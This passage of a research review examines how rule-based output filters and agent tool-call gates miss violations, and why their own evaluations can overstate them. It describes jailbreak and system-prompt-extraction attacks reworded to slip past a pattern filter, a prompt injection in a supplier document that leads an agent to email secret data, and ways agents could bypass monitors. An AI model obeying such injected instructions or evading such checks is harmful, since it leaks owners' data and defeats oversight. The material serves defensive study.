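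Removing the constraint on range or the one on lift clearly lowered detection, removing any of three others lowered it slightly, and removing any of the remaining seven made no clear difference. A neural network given the same subsets of physical quantities improved about as much, from 0.540 to 0.706, so the gain seems to come from what the constraints cover rather than from writing them as logic.

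Even the full set of twelve constraints misses some errors. No constraint uses the aircraft's ceiling (its maximum altitude), so a false ceiling never changes the result. Of 1,810 altered records, 613 broke no constraint, even with bands fitted to all 107 aircraft in the study, because the new values were still plausible. A rule can cover the right field and still miss an error, just as a limit on a drug's maximum dose misses a wrong dose below that limit.

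Missing entries are a further problem because the auditor skips any constraint that needs a blank field. In a test with deliberate falsifications, 74% of false entries got past it, and 96% did when the falsifier could also leave up to two fields blank. A text filter that allows text by default has the same weakness when its extractor returns nothing.

### A check limited to 25 entries

In the aircraft study, the gaps depended on which constraints the auditor had. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) describe a deliberately narrow check in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*. Their system answers questions from a knowledge graph with missing links. When the graph lacks a link the system needs, such as a person's place of birth, the system searches text for a candidate and checks it before using it.

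One check rejects a candidate link that conflicts with the graph, such as a second, different date of birth for the same person. This works only for relations that take a single value, so Kang and colleagues listed 15 of them by hand and added 10 keywords to match the names of similar relations. The check passes any other kind of link, even one that names the wrong employer. It also doesn't test whether the two ends of a link are the right types of thing, so it would accept a person as an employer's headquarters.

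The check may rarely reject a link, even for the listed relations. The system looks for a new link only where the graph has no value for that relation, so a conflict should arise only with a link added earlier in the same run. The list can also make the check reject correct links. It includes "spouse", so if the graph records someone's first marriage, the check will reject the second.

Two other checks apply to every link, including those the list doesn't cover. One counts the articles that mention both ends of the link, and the other asks a language model whether the text supports it. Both reject a link when they find too little evidence, which is a form of default deny. Between 24% and 50% of the links that the system rejected were correct, because most correct links never appear in a single passage. Of the correct links that systems proposed, 76% to 96% had no supporting passage.

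This design resembles an output filter more than the aircraft auditor does, because a program compares proposed relations with a written list. But the relations feed a chain of reasoning instead of going straight to a reader.

### When the answer key has gaps too

A tester needs labels showing which outputs were violations to measure a filter's errors, and these labels can be incomplete in the same way as the rules. Sun (2026) examined this problem in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* for relation extraction, where a model lists the relations among the people, places and organisations in a document.

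Sun's rules state which relations imply others. For example, if A is B's spouse, then B is A's spouse. Sun kept the ten of 103 candidate rules that applied at least 20 times in the development documents and held at least half the time in both the development and training documents. A program uses these rules to find facts missing from a model's answer and reports them to the model, which then revises the answer. The rules mostly add relations, whereas an output filter would block them, so this study is more useful as evidence about measurement than about filtering.

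GPT-5.2 extracted relations from 998 documents, and Sun scored the same answers against two sets of annotations. The original set, DocRED, misses many true relations. Re-DocRED, a later revision, adds 22,754 facts to these documents. The table gives the F1 score for relations, as in the first section, and the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied.

| Method | Rules satisfied | F1, original key | F1, revised key |
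|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 10% | 0.298 | 0.286 |
| Revision with feedback from the rules | 100% | 0.294 | 0.296 |
| Revision with the model's own criticism | 7% | 0.329 | 0.272 |

Feedback based on the rules raised the share of satisfied rules from 10% to 100% but hardly changed the accuracy of the answers, so a perfect score on the rules was a poor indicator of accuracy.

The choice of answer key mattered more. Revision with the model's own criticism ranked first of eight methods under the original key, and revision with the rules ranked fifth. Under the revised key, revision with the rules ranked first. Self-criticism had led the model to delete relations, 31% of which were true under the revised key, compared with 14% under the original. The model's score under the original key had improved when it deleted true facts that the annotators had missed.

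A filter test can go wrong in the same way. If the people labelling outputs mark only the listed drug pairs as violations, they will mark the sentence recommending tadalafil with nitroglycerin as permitted. If a filter blocks that sentence, the test will count it as a false block, and a filter with a shorter list will score better.

Sun's comparison also gives a nearly direct measure of coverage. The ten rules were sensible and the data mostly obeyed them, but they could derive only 6.8% of the facts that Re-DocRED added. The annotators hadn't used these rules to find the missing facts, so their additions are a fairly independent sample of what was missing. However, the figure concerns omitted facts, not forbidden statements, and a list built for another purpose might do much better.

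### The same request in other words

Experiments can also keep the rules fixed and vary the text. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested a filter of eight search patterns against attacks on language model applications. The filter checks requests rather than outputs, but it uses the same kind of matching as a simple output filter. Most of the targets were dummy programs that echo what they receive.

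The patterns address jailbreaks and attempts to make an application reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). Maiorano first ran a fixed set of 17 attacks, including eight of these two kinds, and the filter removed every finding in both categories. The next test used 60 attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then reworded each one in five ways meant to keep its purpose.

| Test set | Jailbreaks blocked | System-prompt attacks blocked |
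|---|---|---|
| 60 attacks, original wording | 4 of 20 | 2 of 8 |
| 300 reworded versions | 5 of 100 | 0 of 40 |

Over all 60 attacks, including the kinds the patterns don't address, the block rate fell from 10% to 2% after rewording (p = 0.004). The calculation assumes that the five versions of each attack are independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value implies. Maiorano also checked only 15 of the 300 versions by hand to see whether they kept the original attack's purpose.

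The filter's effectiveness fell more between the fixed set and the larger one than it did when attacks were reworded. In the two categories it was written for, the filter removed every finding on the fixed set but blocked only 6 of 28 attacks (21%) on the larger set before any rewording, so testing on the fixed set alone would have suggested complete protection.

Maiorano's first measurements on the larger set were misleading in another way. Two of the targets limited how many requests a user could send per second, and they seemed to block 98% to 100% of the attacks. When the test sent requests more slowly, the target with this limit but no patterns blocked none of the attacks, and the target with both blocked exactly as many as the patterns alone. A high block rate can come from a part of the system that doesn't check the text.

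### Blocking the listed words

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card. *Don't Say It!* compared two ways of enforcing this rule on 194 Italian cards. One was the advance ban described in the first section, which removed 2,171 tokens for a single phrase and an average of 469 per card.

The other method, a runtime check, tests each word after the model has finished it and bans nothing in advance. If the word shares a stem with a forbidden one, the program goes back to the start of that word, blocks the token it began with and lets the model continue. Common words such as "per" and "la" therefore remain available except where the model has used them to begin a rejected word. Google's Gemma 3 4B had no recorded violations of the list under this check.

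But players of Taboo also may not say the target word. Using it is therefore a known violation, even though the word was neither on the list nor forbidden in the prompt. The table shows how often the descriptions contained the target word.

| Model | No restriction | Tokens banned in advance | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 4.1% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
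| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | 12.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Blocking the listed words seems to have made gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, more likely to use the unlisted one. With reasoning switched on, the runtime check raised the number of descriptions that gave away the target from 8 to 24. For Gemma, the number rose from 3 to 7, which could easily be chance. The previous section left open whether a model that can't recommend sildenafil would recommend tadalafil instead. These results don't answer that question for drugs, but they are a reason to test for such substitutions before relying on regeneration.

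When the prompt asked the models to avoid the listed words but nothing enforced this, the target word appeared in only 1.5% to 3.1% of descriptions. For gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, the rate fell from 12.9% to 3.1%, although the instruction didn't mention the target word. The models may have understood what the list was for. However, about a quarter of the descriptions from gpt-oss-20b without reasoning broke the listed rules. The two enforcement methods almost entirely prevented such violations.

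The study is only a partial guide to output filters, because its methods act while the model is writing and the forbidden items are single words or phrases. One advantage is that the experimenters knew at least one thing the list left out.

### Why a matcher cannot count its own misses

Gemma's record of no violations may be unreliable, because the program that scored the finished descriptions used the same Italian stemming tools as the runtime check. A filter scored by its own rules gets a perfect result no matter how many violations it misses, which was also the problem with the acupuncture checker in the first section.

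Suppose a model produces 100 violating outputs and the matcher recognises 70 of them. The filter blocks those 70 and releases 30, and the matcher counts no violations among the released outputs. If the matcher were broken and recognised nothing, the filter would release all 100 and the count would still be zero. A count of zero therefore can't be evidence of recall.

Such a count can still expose faults in the surrounding program. For gpt-oss-20b with the runtime check, the scorer found about three violations in 194 descriptions with reasoning and one without. The scorer would have found none if it and the check had treated the text identically, so they must have differed, perhaps in how they split the text into words.

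The count misses any form that the shared tools don't recognise. Human readers found that 6.35% of the descriptions written under enforcement switched into another language. An English translation of a forbidden Italian word usually has a different stem, so neither program would detect it.

A similar limit applies to a study of software requirements. In *Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring*, Ibrahim (2026) had a language model choose product features from a fixed catalogue, based on a customer's description. A program then tested each selection against four structural rules: compulsory features had to be present, some groups needed exactly one choice, others needed at least one, and every feature had to belong to a selected parent. If a check failed, the model received the error and tried again.

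With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, 35 of 37 projects finished with no structural errors. The other two reached the limit on attempts with six errors between them, or 0.39% of all decisions. A larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, finished all 37 without errors. The loop therefore usually ends in a valid structure, which was not guaranteed, because a model could have kept repeating the same mistake.

The checks don't establish that the customer gets the right product. If the customer asks for voice control and the model selects a touch panel, it still satisfies a rule that requires exactly one control method. Ibrahim says the system can't stop the model from making semantically odd choices. About a quarter of the decisions (24.7%) were structurally valid but not required by the customer's description. Removing the validator can show how many structural errors it prevents, which is one of Ibrahim's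 research questions, but it can't reveal errors that the four checks don't define.

Basciano and colleagues' aircraft study gives an idea of how much an auditor's score can rise when the test data are selected using the same rules the auditor relies on. The study used two benchmarks of altered records. For the first, a program altered a record and kept it only if a reference checker, built on the same physical relations as the auditor, flagged the change. If the checker didn't flag it, the program doubled the alteration and tried again, up to six times. The auditor's AUROC on this benchmark was 0.979 for the test aircraft and 0.934 for a class of aircraft absent from training. For the second benchmark, the label depended only on whether the edit exceeded a set size, and the average AUROC was 0.723. Part of the gap arises because the second benchmark includes changes that no physical check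 could detect, but these are still real errors in a record, and the first benchmark excluded them.

A test can also miss some refusals. Maiorano put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the pattern filter and got exactly the same block rates as with the dummy program. He concluded that the model's safety training had added nothing measurable. But the test counted a request as blocked only if the reply contained a fixed refusal phrase or the server returned certain error codes, so it might have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

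### Logic rules over judgements of meaning

One response to the trouble with wording is to keep written rules but let a language model decide whether their conditions hold. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that does this in *PL-Guard*. Of these systems, it is the closest to the output filters in this report because it judges a model's answer together with the request.

The owner's policy consists of predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of an exchange, and rules that combine them. For example, one rule may say that an exchange is unsafe if the request is harmful and the response gives harmful instructions. For each predicate, a language model reads the exchange and assigns probabilities to the answers "True" and "False". The guard rescales the two so that they add up to 1:

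```
p(predicate) = q(True) / (q(True) + q(False))
```

ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, then calculates the probability that each rule applies. If that probability exceeds 0.5 for a rule about unsafe answers, the guard prompts the model to refuse or rewrite. Otherwise, if it exceeds 0.5 for a rule about needless refusals, the guard prompts the model to answer helpfully.

Probabilities add complications that a simple list doesn't have. ProbLog treats separate predicates as independent unless a rule links them. If the model gives 0.7 to "the request is harmful" and 0.7 to "the response gives harmful instructions", the rule that requires both gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the guard doesn't act. That result is probably too low, because the two conditions tend to occur together.

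A guard that blocked outputs based on the probability that at least one rule applies would block more as its owner added rules. If a policy has ten independent rules, each with a probability of 0.1, the chance that at least one applies is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Chatterji and colleagues avoid this problem by acting on the single most probable rule.

The experiments tested the guard on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. Phi-3-medium wrote the answers and judged the predicates, and a different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored the final answers. The experiments also varied the number of predicates from 4 to 24.

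| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy written in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard, 4 predicates | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| PL-Guard, 8 predicates | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| PL-Guard, 16 predicates | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| PL-Guard, 24 predicates | 0.5% | 14.4% |

The 16-predicate version let through one harmful answer in 200, compared with 44 without a guard and 12 with a language model as judge. But it refused 36 of the 250 harmless requests, while the judge refused 13. Which is better depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal.

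Increasing the number of predicates from 4 to 16 prevented only three more harmful answers, too few to be confident that the longer policy is better. The shortest policy already prevented most of the harmful answers that the longer one did, probably because a predicate such as "the response is harmful" covers anything the model recognises as harmful, even if nobody foresaw it.

This changes where the gaps are. With a rule against recommending any PDE5 inhibitor with any nitrate, a guard like this could block the tadalafil sentence without a table of drug classes, provided the model identifies tadalafil as a PDE5 inhibitor. If it doesn't, the rule fails, and the owner can't find the gap by reading the list. But the owner can see which predicate received the wrong probability, which a judge's single verdict wouldn't show.

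Chatterji and colleagues also scored the answers by searching for typical refusal phrases. By this measure, the model refused 98.8% of harmless requests when the policy was written in the prompt, compared with 33.2% when Qwen scored the answers. Phrase matching counts caveats and hedged answers as refusals. Qwen can also make mistakes, but it doesn't share wording rules or weights with the guard, so its mistakes are less likely to hide the guard's errors.

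### Nobody sampled a live service

The experimenters chose or generated the errors in all these tests. A program altered the aircraft records, the words on the Taboo cards came from a board game, and the attacks and harmful requests came from prepared sets. None of the seven studies sampled violations that a language model produces for users of a live service.

Such tests can show that changing the rules or the wording affects detection, but they can't show how often each kind of request occurs in practice, which coverage depends on. PL-Guard missed one of 200 harmful requests, or 0.5% if each request counts equally. If requests like the one it missed made up a fifth of the harmful requests to some service, and it missed them all, it would let through about 20% of that service's harmful requests.

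## Benchmark trials of policy filters on agents' tool calls

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a function that searches a database or cancels a booking. Written rules are easier to apply to these calls than to prose because the model must name a tool and fill in its arguments. Researchers have tested tool-call filters mainly on benchmarks, which are sets of simulated tasks. In many of them, a second language model plays the customer and a program scores the result.

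### Checking one rebooking call

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight to the next day. (The airline and its rules are invented for illustration.) The agent proposes this call:

```
rebook_flight(reservation_id="R4K7", new_flight="NB212", date="2026-10-12")
```

The gate receives the tool call before anything changes in the booking system. Each argument has a type, so a program can reject a date in the reservation field without interpreting any prose. The tool's name determines which rules apply. The gate then looks up reservation R4K7 in the airline's database and finds the owner, the fare and the status of each flight. It gets the customer's identity from the sign-in system. These facts are trusted state, meaning data that the model can't alter.

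A predicate, which is a condition that is either true or false, combines them:

```
allow if  reservation.customer == signed_in_customer
     and  reservation.fare != "basic_economy"
     and  no flight in the reservation has departed
```

R4K7 is a basic economy booking, so the predicate is false and the gate blocks the call. The agent receives the error message "Rejected: basic economy fares can't be changed" instead of the tool's usual result. It can explain this to the customer or look for an option the policy permits. The gate would still have blocked the call if the customer had falsely claimed to hold a flexible ticket, because it takes the fare from the database.

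*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines a gate in the same way, as a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current database. Its gates only read data and never call a language model. If a gate crashes, the tool call goes ahead, so a bug in a gate can let a violation through just as a missing rule can.

A policy filter's reliability depends partly on where it gets the facts it checks. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, built a gate that compares the customer's ID with the ticket owner's ID before a cancellation, but the agent supplies the customer's ID as an extra argument. An agent that copied the owner's ID from the ticket would pass the check no matter who was asking. Taking the customer's ID from the sign-in system would be safer.

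### Five differences from a text filter

| | Text filter | Tool-call gate |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A program has to find relations in prose. | The tool's name and arguments arrive in labelled fields. |
| Possible actions | The model can write any sentence. | The model can call only the tools it has, though the arguments vary. |
| Whether every action passes the check | The filter can check every answer, but not what the reader does with it. | The gate can check every action, if no route bypasses it. |
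| Use of state | The filter usually has only the conversation. | The gate can look up current records. |
| Default deny | It would block most harmless sentences. | It is practical for a short list of tools. |

In the theory section, recall equals coverage times extraction success. The first difference simplifies this formula because extraction success should be close to 100% with typed arguments, which makes recall roughly equal to coverage. Almost all of the remaining misses therefore come from gaps in the rule list, and a better extractor would help the owner little.

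Whether a call is permitted can depend on state as well as wording. `cancel_reservation("R4K7")` may be fine on Monday but a violation on Wednesday, after the customer has flown. A filter that checked only the wording would have to treat both calls alike.

The gate acts before each call runs, so it is also the kind of monitor covered by Amer and colleagues' Theorem 2. Such a monitor can enforce a policy exactly if a program can recognise each violation as it happens.

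### Most benchmarks state no rules to enforce

A gate needs a rule that a program can check, and most tests of agents don't supply one. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety published between January 2022 and March 2026. They found that 61% gave the agent no security or safety requirements. In one of these, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport but is never told to put safety before the user's request. Another 24% gave only goals with undefined terms, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", so 85% in total had no verifiable requirements. Only seven of the 80 stated requirements that a program or an auditor could check, and the other five were unclear.

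Whether a benchmark states rules for the agent as a whole depends largely on the type of agent. A domain-specific agent, like the airline agent above, has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for those tasks. A general-purpose agent takes open-ended requests and has broad tools, such as a command line or control of a computer's mouse and keyboard. Of the seven benchmarks with checkable requirements, five state rules for the agent as a whole, and all five are for domain-specific agents. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents states such rules, though one has rules for individual tasks.

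Although rules are easier to write for a narrow job, 20 of the 25 domain-specific benchmarks also lacked general rules, and Hong and colleagues had trouble adding them afterwards. In one task from a benchmark for sales agents, the correct response is to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer qualifies. In another task, the question is nearly the same, but the correct response is to answer it. No rule can satisfy both tasks, so the intended policy is inconsistent, which is worse than an incomplete list.

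### How many rules a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues then examined three policies, sentence by sentence or rule by rule, to see whether ordinary code could enforce each requirement. They took one policy from the airline part of τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, and one from CAR-bench, which tests voice assistants in cars. They had language models write the third because MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records, had no policy. The table leaves out statements they judged out of scope, such as a sentence that only describes what a customer's profile contains.

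| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by a program |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) need only simple checks. Most often the program compares a call's arguments with stored data before the call runs, as in the rebooking example. The other simple methods are to reject output in the wrong format, ask the user for confirmation through a fixed procedure, and show a prepared message instead of one the model writes. The remaining five, all from the medical policy, need a program that tracks the order of events or the flow of information between them.

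The 74% is a share of requirements, and it doesn't measure coverage because it ignores how often agents break each one. If agents mostly broke the other 26%, a gate with all 93 rules would have low coverage. The figure also comes from unusually explicit policies. Two of the three benchmarks qualified because they already had checkable rules, and most of the medical policy was generated from a prompt for verifiable rules. Hong and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound, since another engineer might be able to enforce requirements that they could not. That is reasonable for these three policies, but a typical company's policy could well be vaguer.

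### The requirements that resist code

The 33 requirements that Hong and colleagues judged unenforceable fall into four kinds. Some concern tone, such as a rule that a medical assistant stay neutral. Others forbid the agent from inventing information. A third kind requires the agent to follow a procedure, such as asking a customer for personal details before trip details. Those steps presumably take place in conversation, so a gate has no tool call to stop. The last kind requires common sense. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program would have to judge what counts as asking.

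An owner can sometimes rewrite such a rule so that code can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the booking procedure between agents that run one after another, or blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The second rewrite is precise, but it changes the policy and would block payments that the original allowed, such as one to a customer who wrote "I want my money back for the delay".

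For the requirements that remain, Hong and colleagues recommend learned guards, which carry some risk of error.

### Violations and completed tasks

Hong and colleagues measured the effect of gates by running agents on 50 airline tasks, 100 car tasks and 300 medical-records tasks. They also ran agents on 50 medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to make the agent break a rule. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt. Without gates, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one rule that the gates could enforce.

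In the table, "generic tools" means the medical agent wrote its own web requests, and "eight tools" means it had a separate tool for each kind of request. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the gates had no effect on task success.

| Test and model | Runs with a violation, no gates | Tasks completed, no gates | Tasks completed, gates | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
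| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | < 0.01 |
| Medical, GPT-5, generic tools | 39% | 64% | 67% | 0.27 |
| Medical, GPT-5, eight tools | 23% | 59% | 67% | < 0.01 |
| Hostile medical, GPT-5, generic tools | 78% | – | – | – |
| Hostile medical, GPT-5, eight tools | 62% | – | – | – |

Both medical rows use the same gated agent for comparison, and it had the eight tools. Task success never fell, but the improvement is clear in only two of the five comparisons. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 completed 35 of 50 with the gates and 34 without them. A test that small could miss a moderate gain or loss, so the airline results are weak evidence in either direction. Hong and colleagues suggest that gates can help because the agent receives an explanation and tries something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong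 result.

They report violations in 0% of runs with gates, but as with the acupuncture checker, they didn't measure this. They counted violations only in the runs where the gates recorded forbidden calls without blocking them, so the 0% holds "by construction". This guarantee is stronger than any a learned guard can offer, but it covers only the encoded rules. The gates encoded 42 of the 51 airline requirements and 23 of the 57 medical ones, and the medical benchmark already enforced one more. Another ten medical requirements were enforceable in principle, but the team lacked the medical knowledge to write the rules, such as a list of appropriate dosage units for each medicine.

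The violation rates without gates also omit breaches of rules that the gates didn't contain, because the gates couldn't record them. The rates may be too high in another respect, because a run counted as a violation if the agent couldn't supply an extra argument that a gate needed, even if the call itself was harmless.

CAR-bench's own score for following the policy provides a check that is partly independent of the gates, because it relies partly on a language model as judge. This score also rose, from 0.83 to 0.97, when Hong and colleagues added the gates. The remaining gap could come from the one rule that the gates didn't enforce or from mistakes by the judge.

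### When gates fire, help and fail

Reddy and colleagues examined individual gates more closely on the same airline benchmark. Its tools accept any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids, so an agent that cancels a non-refundable booking gets a success message. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failed runs ended with the database in the wrong state and no error from any tool.

With four gates in place, the agent's success rate across five runs of each of the 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new runs of each task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five runs with the gates, compared with 8% without them.

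The gain came mostly from the 26 tasks where at least one gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Blocking a call doesn't ensure that the agent recovers. In one task, the agent kept making calls that the same gate blocked, and it failed all five runs. But in another, where the customer lied to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbade, agents with the gates acted correctly in all 16 runs, while each setup without them succeeded at most once in 16. A better prompt probably wouldn't have helped there, because the problem was false information about the booking, not just ignorance of the rule.

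Reddy and colleagues also compared the calls each gate blocked with the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a block as false if the reference solution made the same call. The table includes a fifth gate that they tested but left out of the main set.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Has the agent read the record before changing it? | 90 | 70 | 20 |
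| Does the baggage change fit the allowance? | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Does the change fit basic economy rules? | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. It always gave the same verdict on the same input, so its errors were repeatable. A list that includes a rule like this may be worse than a shorter list without it. When Reddy and colleagues removed one gate at a time from the set of five, success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate. It rose when they removed any other gate, even the passenger gate, which had no false blocks, so some of these differences are probably noise.

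Gates add little where the tools already check the policy. In the retail part of τ²-Bench, a forbidden cancellation produces an error and changes nothing. Adding a set of gates there reduced successful runs on eight tasks from 40 to 37 out of 64, mainly because a coding mistake blocked corrected attempts that the tool would have accepted. On a second benchmark, a gate that checked whether the requested tool existed was never triggered in 200 tasks.

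The result also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Success rose by 12.4 percentage points on all 50 airline tasks, but by 30 points on eight selected because they had many of the target violations. Even the full set isn't an independent test, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and tried them on the tasks they had. They looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, checkable rules and tasks likely to lead agents to break them, but found none.

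A stronger model reduces the need for gates but doesn't remove it. GPT-5.2 completed 61.2% of the airline tasks without gates and 71.6% with them (p = 0.02). In 43 of 250 runs, it still proposed a call that a gate blocked. Nobody has repeated that test, and the gates seem to have made GPT-5.2 do worse on three tasks.

### Rules that span several calls

Some violations are combinations of calls that are harmless separately. An agent may be allowed to read the customer database and to post updates to a public project page, but not to read customer records and then post them there. A filter that judges each call separately has no rule against that combination.

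*ToolGuardian* includes a small experiment on how missing rules affect a gate meant to block unsafe tool use. It used 20 scenarios, 12 with single tool calls and eight with sequences of calls. With the full set of rules, the gate made the right decision in all 20. The paper cautions that its scenarios and rules were designed together, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the rules would cover real use. The experiment then removed the rules about sequences from a version of the gate written in ordinary Python. This version still handled all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but let through four unsafe sequences, so a test using only single calls would have missed the failures.

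A language model that judged the same scenarios made a different mix of errors. Without the explicit rules in its prompt, the model let through only one unsafe scenario but wrongly blocked four safe ones. A learned guard might therefore catch violations that no rule describes. However, the published scores imply that only six of the 20 scenarios were safe, so this guard blocked most of the safe ones.

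*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* handles sequences in a more general way. The theory section quoted its rule against sending out data that is both tainted and secret. The system, called FORGE, records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with links from each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Two further rules work out what is tainted:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
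Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
```

The first rule marks untrusted input as tainted, and the second marks any event that depends on a tainted one. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to send company data to an outsider, then opens a confidential file, and then tries to email an outside address. The email depends on the untrusted document, so it is tainted. A similar pair of rules marks the email as carrying a secret, and FORGE blocks it. The rules don't need to recognise the hidden instruction. In five trials of this attack with GPT-4.1 mini, an agent with only a warning in its prompt sent the secret data every time, and an agent with FORGE never did. Both completed the harmless version of the task in all five trials.

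Besides the policy, the guarantee depends on FORGE intercepting every action the policy covers and receiving accurate facts. An agent that opens its own network connection outside the monitored software bypasses the check. The rules also use a closed-world reading, so if nobody has labelled a confidential file as sensitive, FORGE treats it as harmless and the email can go out. The tadalafil problem is similar, but the gap there is in the drug classes rather than the labels.

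Tracking influence can also block too much. FORGE assumes that each message from the model depends on everything in the conversation before it, so a single untrusted document may taint all later actions. The table shows this effect for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that agents read. In all four setups, the program also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

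| Defence added | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A list of allowed tools, chosen for each task by a language model | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, rules about where each argument came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, no important action after any untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% |

These results qualify the finding by Hong and colleagues that gates don't reduce task success. A gate that checks whether a flight has departed blocks only what the airline wants blocked, but a rule against any important action after untrusted input also blocks many legitimate tasks, because reading an email and acting on it is ordinary office work.

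On τ²-Bench, FORGE's policies were closer to the airline type, and the results agree with those of Reddy and colleagues. With Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as agents, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, where the tools already do much of the checking. Gemini's success on airline tasks, however, fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

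### Free text inside an argument

Filtering tool calls has less of an advantage over filtering text when an argument can hold free text. Suppose an agent has a tool, `run_shell`, that runs any command, and a rule forbids `rm -r /srv/bookings` because it deletes the airline's bookings. The agent could delete the same files with `find /srv/bookings -delete`, or write a short program that does it. The gate still receives a tool name and a typed argument, but the type is just "text", so this one tool allows a practically unlimited number of actions.

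Program code, web pages and message bodies have the same problem. A gate can check exactly who will receive an email, but checking whether the body reveals a patient's diagnosis means interpreting prose, which requires an extractor with all the weaknesses described earlier. FORGE's designers found a similar limit on AgentDojo. After discounting attacks whose tool calls FORGE had entirely blocked, they found that the rest had succeeded through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check.

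A rule's conditions can also depend on free text. One of FORGE's airline rules blocks a booking with luggage unless the customer asked for luggage, and another depends on the customer's stated reason for cancelling. The call is structured, but the program has to find the request or the reason in the conversation. If a customer writes "I'm bringing my skis" and the program looks only for the word "bag", it will block a correct booking.

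An owner can partly avoid the problem by giving the agent narrower tools. In the medical test by Hong and colleagues, replacing the generic tools with eight specific ones cut the share of runs with violations from 39% to 23% before they added any gates, and from 78% to 62% with hostile users. Task success without gates also fell, from 64% to 59%.

Narrow tools suit domain-specific agents, but a general-purpose coding agent needs a command line, and rules about what a tool can do don't distinguish good uses from bad ones well. *ToolGuardian* also tested whether rules could decide which tools to admit, using eight benign tools and eight with hidden malicious behaviour. When the rules drew on an analysis of the tools' source code, they rejected seven of the malicious tools but also two benign ones. One was an ordinary terminal program, rejected because it could run other programs and capture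 the screen. The other six benign tools got only restricted access.

A monitor at the operating system level can check the effect of a command instead of its wording. The operating system carries out every deletion, however the agent phrases the command, so the monitor can stop both commands against the bookings folder. But it is harder at that level to tell what an action is for. *ToolGuardian* notes that a record of system calls shows that a program opened a network connection, but may not show whether the connection was routine or was sending out stolen data.

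Rules about the order of events can also help, because they don't require the gate to interpret the text. In a trial with a coding assistant, FORGE blocked the agent from publishing its code until one scanner had checked every recent edit for common programming faults and another had checked for passwords left in the code. This rule is easy to enforce exactly, but the scanners can still miss faults or passwords.

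### The cost of an incomplete permitted list

Under default deny, the list of permitted tools can also have gaps. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *VerifierBench*, where they asked language models to write programs that check whether an agent has completed a task correctly. These programs judge finished solutions rather than block calls as an agent works, but some contain the same kind of list.

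In one banking task, the agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. It could also look up the customer's past disputes, which only reads data. GPT-6 Astra, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, wrote a checker with a list of permitted tools but left this lookup off the list. The checker treated the lookup as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine correct solutions in the test. GPT-6 Astra made the same omission in a second banking task, and its checker again rejected all nine correct solutions.

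Testing the checker on a complete correct solution could have revealed the mistake. But the model's test solution also lacked the query, and the test failed because the model had used up its allowance for running the task's software. The model submitted the checker anyway and reported that the testing was incomplete. A test written by someone else, which *ToolGuardian* recommends for future work on such rules, might have included the query.

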